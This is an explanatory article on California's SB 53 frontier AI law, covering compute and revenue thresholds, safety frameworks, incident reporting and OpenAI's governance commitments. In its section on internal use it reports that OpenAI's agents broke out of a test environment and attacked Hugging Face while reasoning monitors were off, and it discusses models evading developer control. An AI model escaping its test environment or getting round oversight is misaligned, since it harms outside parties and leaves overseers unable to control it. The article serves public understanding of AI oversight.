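# California's governance and incident reporting rules for frontier AI developers

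## What is California's frontier AI law, and whom does it bind?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) is a California law about the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train such models must publish basic facts about each release, report certain serious incidents to the state, and leave their safety staff free to raise concerns. The largest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act does not require anyone to get the state's permission to train or release a model, and it does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

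Several states have considered bills on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and California's was the first to become law, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

Whether the Act binds a company depends on how much computation was used to train its model and on the company's yearly revenue. Companies rarely publish the amount of computation, and people who study the law disagree about how to count it.

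### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In 2024 he had carried a much stronger bill, SB 1047, through the Legislature. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and adjusted the bill's scope. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant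 to train a covered model. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computation for a first offence and 30% for a repeat.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to how it chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill held even the most basic functions of a large system to stringent standards, without considering whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if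 Congress did nothing.

Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, to supply the missing evidence. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose principles rest on a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi et al. later interpreted this to mean that the state trusts the companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that government bodies then check the companies' claims.

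Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that report during the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the early July version for a hearing on 16 July. That version covered anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. It set the casualty figure for a catastrophe at more than 100 people, and it let the Attorney General redefine by regulation who was covered from 2027. The committee's amendments added a revenue floor of $100 million and yearly independent audits from 2030.

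The September amendments reversed much of this. They raised the revenue floor to $500 million, dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions and gave the Department of Technology a power to advise on them. A few changes broadened the bill. The casualty figure had fallen to 50 by September, and companies below the revenue floor, which the July amendments would have left out, were covered again with lighter duties. The Senate agreed to the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

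The law Newsom signed kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which he had criticised in 2024. The duties on developers of models above that threshold became far lighter, which eases his concern about stifling innovation but doesn't address his concern about dangerous models below the threshold.

### Two tiers of developer

The definitions build on one another. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives four that matter here:

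- A **foundation model** is an AI model with a broad training data set, a design aimed at general output, and the capacity for adaptation to a wide range of tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
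- A **frontier developer** is a person (which in law includes a company) who has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, so the Act can apply before the model exists. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 enters the upper tier in January 2027. The text does not limit the $500 million to revenue from AI or from California.

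| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Write, publish, follow and yearly review a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | No | Yes |
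| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about compliance with its own framework | No | Yes |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing covered employees, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
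| Face the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the enacted text applies it to every frontier developer. The penalty clause (last row of the table) covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must publish and report but faces no civil penalty for failing to.

Three state bodies run the scheme, and none of them approves models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, which the Act defines narrowly, and their confidential summaries about internal use. It must review these submissions. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES may review those reports. From 1 January 2027, it must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised report each year. If a federal rule on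 incident reporting is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, Cal OES may let developers comply with that rule instead.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. The Attorney General also receives disclosures from covered employees and must produce an anonymised report on them each year from 2027. The Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions annually. The Act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

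### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Frameworks, risk summaries and the ban on false statements all refer to "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase fixes how far most of the Act reaches. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

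- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to it. Under a separate clause, a loss in the value of equity does not count as a loss of property.

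The exclusion for public information reflects advice from the working group, which urged lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little risk. Guiding an untrained group past the steps where such groups usually fail adds much more, and falls within the definition if the likely harm is great enough.

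Some large harms stay outside. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model, step by step, through an attack on a power grid. On the plain wording this does not fit the second item, because humans are supervising the model, however bad the damage. The July version of the bill would have caught it, since it listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", where the final text has only the single incident, so a fraud that a model repeats against ten thousand separate victims may never add up to $1 billion in the legal sense. A stock-market panic does not count at all, because of the equity clause. (The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", which makes the set of risks that an employee may report somewhat wider.)

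### Working out whether a model is over the line

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic steps per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two steps, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

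For a model with 200 billion parameters and 60 trillion training tokens, the sum is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is 72% of the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. Now the developer spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. The Act adds this to the original run. The total is 1.12 × 10^26, and the model is over the line. (Without the extra stage, a model of this size would have needed about 83 trillion tokens to get there.)

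The formula is rougher for reinforcement learning than for the original training run, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning is spent on the model generating attempts. The Act has no clause on whether a developer must count that compute, or the compute used to make synthetic training data or in abandoned trial runs. A company at 90% of the threshold therefore has some room to argue about whether the law covers it, while a company at five times the threshold does not.

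### Which companies are probably covered

Published accounts disagree about whether any model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, but at least one appears to. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training computation, lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data set above that level. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the Act. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Given these estimates, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* looks plainly wrong in saying that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that it lies "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

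Epoch's estimate would have to be five times too high for Brookings to be right about Grok 4, and 500 times too high for the model to fall even two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Older models don't support Brookings's claim either. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations, about the same as GPT-4, which already puts it within a factor of ten of the threshold.

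These are outsiders' estimates, and some of them are weak. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure "Speculative", with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may or may not exceed the threshold. A law-firm note on JD Supra noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing it. Still, Singer and Phillips-Robins reached much the same view in October 2025, writing that outside analysts put a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon.

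The Brookings claim also becomes weaker over time as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its extrapolation gives around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Enough hardware already exists for training runs of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025, about 17 times its level two years earlier. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a common assumption for large training runs, a million of them would reach the Act's threshold in about three days.

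Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the Act, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This estimate is hard to reconcile with its claim about models, since a company that has neither trained nor begun to train a frontier model is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The list is more plausible as a set of companies that are probably covered. The evidence on computation is strongest for xAI, which Brookings does not name, and good for OpenAI. Anthropic's position is uncertain on Epoch's numbers, but the company considered itself a frontier developer, since its letter supporting the bill refers to "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Brookings gives no figures on computation for Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, and their place on the list rests on their size and the direction of the trend.

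### Hard cases

Computation is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Singer and Phillips-Robins observed that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were below the threshold in October 2025, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. Newsom raised the same objection in 2024, and the Legislature more or less conceded it in the Act's opening findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that a further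 law may then be needed.

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Curl (2025) warned in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a company could train a big teacher, distil it, and release a student that falls outside the Act. Curl seems to be right about the student under the Act's text, because its training run is counted separately. If training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, the company is still a frontier developer, and if it is a large one, its framework must cover its internal use of the teacher. However, it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, which is the model the public uses. A company that distils another developer's teacher may have no obligations under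 the Act.

The Act is harder to apply to firms that fine-tune another company's model. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Curl argues that if Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, the Act seems to add the computation from Alibaba's original training to the small amount Airbnb uses, and the total might make Airbnb a frontier developer. He adds that Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total.

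The wording gives Airbnb a decent defence. A frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" computing power at the level of the threshold. Airbnb would have used only a tiny fraction of that, and Alibaba the rest. But the same sentence measures computing power by the specifications for a frontier model, which include modifications to "a preceding foundation model". The first reading seems more natural, but, as Curl also notes, it would let application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI fine-tune powerful open-weight models and deploy them with little oversight. He would count all the computation but limit the definition of frontier developer to companies with a substantial business in AI development, which would exclude Airbnb but still cover Google and Microsoft.

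The Act exempts neither foreign developers nor developers that publish their weights. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, regardless of residence, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, which fits an open-weight release. A Chinese company that passed the threshold and released its model to Californians would on paper owe the same reports as OpenAI, though a penalty against it could be hard to enforce. It is unclear how long an open-weight developer remains responsible for its model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for a clause releasing the original developer from responsibility once an unaffiliated party had substantially modified the model, but the enacted text contains no such clause.

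The same groups criticized the revenue test, drawing on the working group's own report. The report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small entities can build risky models (DeepSeek was the example) and because a revenue figure may cover established companies that are only experimenting with AI. The law's two tiers partly address these concerns, since revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the law and a small developer above the computing threshold still has to report incidents. But a small developer, such as a company with $100 million in revenue, need not publish a framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk, however dangerous its model. Its transparency report need only give its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

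Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich parent cannot avoid the upper tier by putting its AI work into a subsidiary that earns little. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with revenue of $50 million is therefore in the upper tier if it belongs to a group that earns $3 billion. However, the Act does not define "control", and AI laboratories often have large investors who own a minority stake. It is unclear whether the revenue of an investor with a fifth of the shares and a board seat would count.

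Only the Legislature can change these definitions. The Act gives the Department of Technology only the power to recommend changes, although Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must assess whether "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and report to the Legislature. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should also aim for definitions that a company can apply to itself before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A measure of capability would cover efficient and distilled models, but a company could not apply it before training because the model would not yet exist.

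The department may propose criteria other than computation and revenue, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The working group had pointed to the European Union's AI Act as a model of such flexibility. The Act's default threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of California's, but the EU regulator can also weigh a model's capabilities, its data and its number of users, and a scientific panel can flag models below the threshold. California has no equivalent way to decide that an individual model is covered. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices the state has to make.

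## What must a company's safety framework and internal governance cover?

A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, and publish it on its website. The Act defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. The Act requires the company to describe its approach to each of ten topics but almost never specifies what that approach should be, so two companies with opposite policies can both comply.

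A framework probably needs a minimum level of detail to comply. A page that merely promises to take incidents seriously contains no protocol. Courts must also construe the Act liberally in favour of its purposes, so the Attorney General could argue that such a page isn't a compliant framework. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

The framework must cover frontier models and catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. It need not cover discrimination, children's safety or political disinformation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules.

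### The ten topics

The table follows the statutory list in AGORA's copy of the Act.

| Topic | What the company must describe | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it builds national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework | Which standards, and how closely to follow them |
| Capability thresholds | How it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them | Where each threshold lies, which tests to run, whether to use several tiers |
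| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to the test results | Which safeguards, and how much risk may remain |
| Review before use | How it reviews the results and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and what result would stop a release |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to use, how often and with what access |
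| Updating | How it revises the framework, and how it tells that a changed model needs a new transparency report | What triggers a revision, and how large a change to a model counts |
| Security of weights | How it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders | The level of protection |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Its monitoring and response procedures |
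| Internal governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out all these processes | Every role, committee and check |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | How much access and autonomy a model gets, and who watches it |

Thresholds, mitigations and review before use are steps in one process. Suppose a company is worried about biological weapons. It sets a threshold at the ability to guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. It then picks a test, perhaps a set of laboratory problems that it also gives to human virologists, and a score that counts as reaching the threshold. If a model reaches that score, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering conversations. Before release, someone reviews the results and decides whether the safeguards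 are good enough. The company chooses how to carry out each step. The Act doesn't require it to hold the model back after a bad review unless it has written that it will.

However, the company can't choose what the thresholds are for. They must identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which under the Act starts at just over 50 casualties. If a company's only biological threshold were a pandemic that kills millions, it would leave out most of that range and would struggle to show that it had covered the topic.

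The Act doesn't name any standards. The obvious candidates mostly cover how an organisation should manage risk, and they don't set a capability level at which a developer must hold a model back. Relying on "industry-consensus best practices" is also somewhat circular, because the field has so few companies that the consensus comes largely from the ones the Act regulates.

CSIS reads the topic on third parties as leaving their use optional, though it could also be read as assuming that every company uses some. CSIS's reading seems right, since legislators dropped mandatory independent audits from the bill. When a company releases a model, it must still disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that they were not involved at all. Illinois has since made third-party evaluation compulsory. The EU's Code also requires it, but signatories can skip it if the model is similar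 to one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

Security is a separate topic because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The Act mentions insiders as well as outsiders, so a framework that dealt only with outside hackers would be incomplete. A company might limit how much data can leave its servers at once, or require two people to approve any copying of weights. The company has less freedom on incidents than on other topics, because the Act defines a critical safety incident and sets the reporting deadlines. Those deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may discover and report fewer of them.

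Internal use matters because developers often run their newest models on their own code and research before releasing them, and those models may have access to the systems that are supposed to control them. The Act calls for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but it doesn't define the word. The separate requirement on internal use has no such qualifier. A model that only a few researchers use may therefore not need the review, but the company still needs some plan for managing its risks.

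The Act also doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether a safety test counts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning during those evaluations. A company that promises to monitor "internal deployment" could dispute whether the promise covers such tests. It could avoid the dispute by naming tests in its framework.

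### Internal governance

The Act's single line on internal governance requires the framework to describe how the company institutes practices "to ensure implementation of these processes". The Act does not require the company to set up a board committee, appoint a safety officer or commission an audit. The only requirement that involves the board is in the whistleblower chapter. At least once a quarter, the company must show its officers and directors what safety staff have disclosed through its anonymous channel and how it responded.

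One way a company can fill this gap is to name a senior officer who is accountable for the framework, including any missed tests. The officer's reporting line matters, because a head of product who supervises the officer can overrule them to protect a launch.

Release sign-off ties this responsibility to the decision to release a model. In a strong version, engineers cannot release a model until named people have recorded their approval, and anyone who overrides an objection must give written reasons. In a weak version, the safety team advises the chief executive, who decides alone. Either version counts as "internal governance practices" under the Act.

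Board reporting gives directors a regular view of test results, incidents and exceptions to the rules. It works better if the responsible officer reports to them directly, since management might soften a summary. In an internal audit, staff who did not do the safety work check whether it was done. An auditor could take the last five releases, compare the date of each risk assessment with the launch date, and look for assessments that were late or missing. This would catch a company ignoring its own thresholds, but it wouldn't reveal that the thresholds were too lax.

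The recognised standards cover internal governance in more detail than SB 53 does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented roles and executive responsibility for decisions about AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, adds internal audits at planned intervals by impartial auditors, and a review by top management. Under the EU's Code, signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring the most serious risks, and for giving the board assurance about how the company manages them. California does not make any of these standards mandatory. But a company that says in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 has arguably promised to carry out internal audits, and must then do so.

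The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, offers another approach to internal governance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord has no legal force of its own, but California law would bind a large frontier developer to the four layers if the developer copied them into its framework.

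### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may conclude that the framework still works and change nothing. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell from an unchanged framework whether the company reviewed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a law-firm summary, overstates the requirement by saying that companies must update the document every year.

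If the company does make a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version together with a justification. The Act does not define "material". Correcting a job title surely isn't, and dropping a test for biological risk surely is. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification, so a company can loosen its rules as long as it does so openly. It can't give a dishonest reason, because the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. (Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.)

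A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so for a time it can follow rules that the public has not seen. Suppose a company relaxes a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that would have failed the old test, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The company would say that it complied with its framework as amended. The Attorney General could reply that a framework is a document the company must publish, so the old version applied until 31 March. The Act does not settle which version applies. The transparency report due at release might reveal the change sooner, since it must summarise the risk assessments that the company made under its framework.

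### Why a self-written document binds the company

Before SB 53, several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily and could abandon them at any time. The Legislature acknowledged these frameworks in the Act's findings but judged that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Brookings sees much of the law as making mandatory what large companies already claimed to do.

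A large frontier developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it can face a civil penalty if it does not comply with that framework. The state does not need to show that breaking a commitment in the framework caused harm, or that another company would need the same practice.

How strictly a framework binds a company therefore depends on its wording. A company that writes "We will have an outside laboratory test every model for biological risk before release" breaks its commitment the first time it skips the test, while "We may seek outside input" creates almost no duty. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has taken advantage of this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The coalition calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's older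 Preparedness Framework, with outside testing reduced to something the company "may" obtain. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, companies have an incentive to be vague, because a company with a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, even if it is much safer.

A company may also redact parts of the published framework when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires it to keep the full text for five years. The duty to comply presumably extends to the redacted passages, although only someone with the full text could tell whether the company had followed them.

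### The Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI

One company, OpenAI, has accepted much more specific governance duties under a different body of law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit. In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the reorganisation, relying on commitments from OpenAI.

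Several of these concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
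- Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive. The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter.
- The nonprofit must warn the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority.

On safety and security questions, the committee and the company's own board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee can halt a release even if it meets the company's thresholds. This power goes well beyond anything in SB 53, since a company that has met its own thresholds has generally done what its framework requires.

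The memorandum rests on charity law. The Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives California's Attorney General supervision of charities that hold assets in the state, including OpenAI's nonprofit. The restructuring affected those assets, which gave the Attorney General bargaining power that would not exist with a company that no charity controls, such as Meta. The memorandum applies only to the two parties, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Breaking it would not in itself violate SB 53, but if OpenAI had written the same commitment into its framework, both the memorandum and SB 53 would apply.

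There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, points out that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. It also found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's directors are part-time. The coalition considers the restructuring a loss for the public, and such staff may exist without public evidence of them. Still, a part-time committee that relies on the company for its information would struggle to notice problems the company had missed.

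Its independence is also fairly limited. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, according to the coalition. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to have at least one more such director, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching condition. With about a month left, OpenAI had not named anyone. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition had called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, chiefly because directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security decisions.

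### Should companies write their own rules?

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report argues for SB 53's approach. Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because responding too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. "Trust but verify" is meant to ease this dilemma, because companies' disclosures can inform later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

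This is a good argument against putting particular tests into a statute. If a 2024 law had made one biology exam the measure of danger, and every new model now passed it, companies would still be running the exam and learning nothing from it. Worse, a legislature that set the pass mark too low could give official approval to a dangerous model.

The argument assumes that companies will use their freedom to keep their rules up to date. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Not For Private Gain notes that by September 2026 OpenAI had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Meanwhile, it had designated a new model, Astra, as having critical cyber capabilities, a level for which the framework did not yet specify safeguards. OpenAI had paused some of its work on the model and promised an update in August. The company did react, but it was still working out the safeguards when it already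 needed them, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

A further objection is that "trust but verify" currently relies much more on trust than on verification. Under the Act, Cal OES receives incident reports and summaries that the companies write themselves, but it has no express power to inspect a laboratory or demand the underlying test results. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, but must first learn of the breach. CSIS reports that the researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led work on risk mitigation for the EU's Code, has argued for outside evaluation in the EU because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

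The Carnegie paper doesn't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. It says California needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and it lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, co-wrote the paper and now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has since joined Cal OES. Their inside experience is useful, but some of the co-authors are assessing an idea they helped create, or one their current employers must apply or obey.

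The case for flexibility seems much weaker for governance than for capability thresholds. Nobody knows exactly which test will reveal a dangerous model in two years, but banks and listed companies have long used independent audits and board oversight. A rule that someone other than the product team must approve a release would not go out of date as models improve. The state could require a named officer, a recorded sign-off and a yearly audit while leaving the technical thresholds to the companies. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations go further and would have the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

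## What must companies publish at release and tell the state about internal use?

A framework describes how a company plans to handle catastrophic risk in general. The Act also requires two kinds of report about what the company has done. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a model. A large frontier developer must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

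### The report at release

Every frontier developer must state seven basic facts about the model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The seven facts are roughly what a product page would list, and only the summaries give readers much information about safety.

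The Act sets no length or format for the summaries. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A large developer could reduce a 200-page biological assessment to one paragraph, as long as the paragraph wasn't misleading. It can also put everything in a system card, the long technical document that leading laboratories already publish with new models.

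The report is due by the time the model is released, and no agency has to read it first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September 2026, the day of the model's release and the latest date the Act allows. Before the launch, OpenAI had described some of the remaining risks but kept further details of its testing for the card, so outsiders could not study those details before the release.

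OpenAI then revised the card several times. On 9 September it added detail about the limits of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. The Act doesn't expressly require companies to correct a report after release. A company that knew of a serious error and kept repeating the wrong figure would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, but the Act doesn't specify whether leaving an old page online counts as repeating it.

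### Deployment and substantial modification

Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This includes limited releases. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes and a security product (Anthropic, 2026), but those customers are still third parties who use the model. Giving a model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment, so a company can send an unreleased model to a testing laboratory without publishing a report.

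The exception applies when development or evaluation is the "primary purpose", which is open to dispute. Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to 50 banks for three months, charges each a fee and asks for feedback. It could call this an evaluation, but if the banks use the model for their daily work and the company rarely reads the feedback, the primary purpose looks like ordinary use, in which case the report was due the day the banks got access.

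A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report. The Act mostly leaves the meaning of that phrase to large developers, who must explain in their frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no explicit test. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, partly to determine whether it needs to update its report. OpenAI could argue that this passage describes its method, but the passage doesn't specify how large a change would lead to a new report in California.

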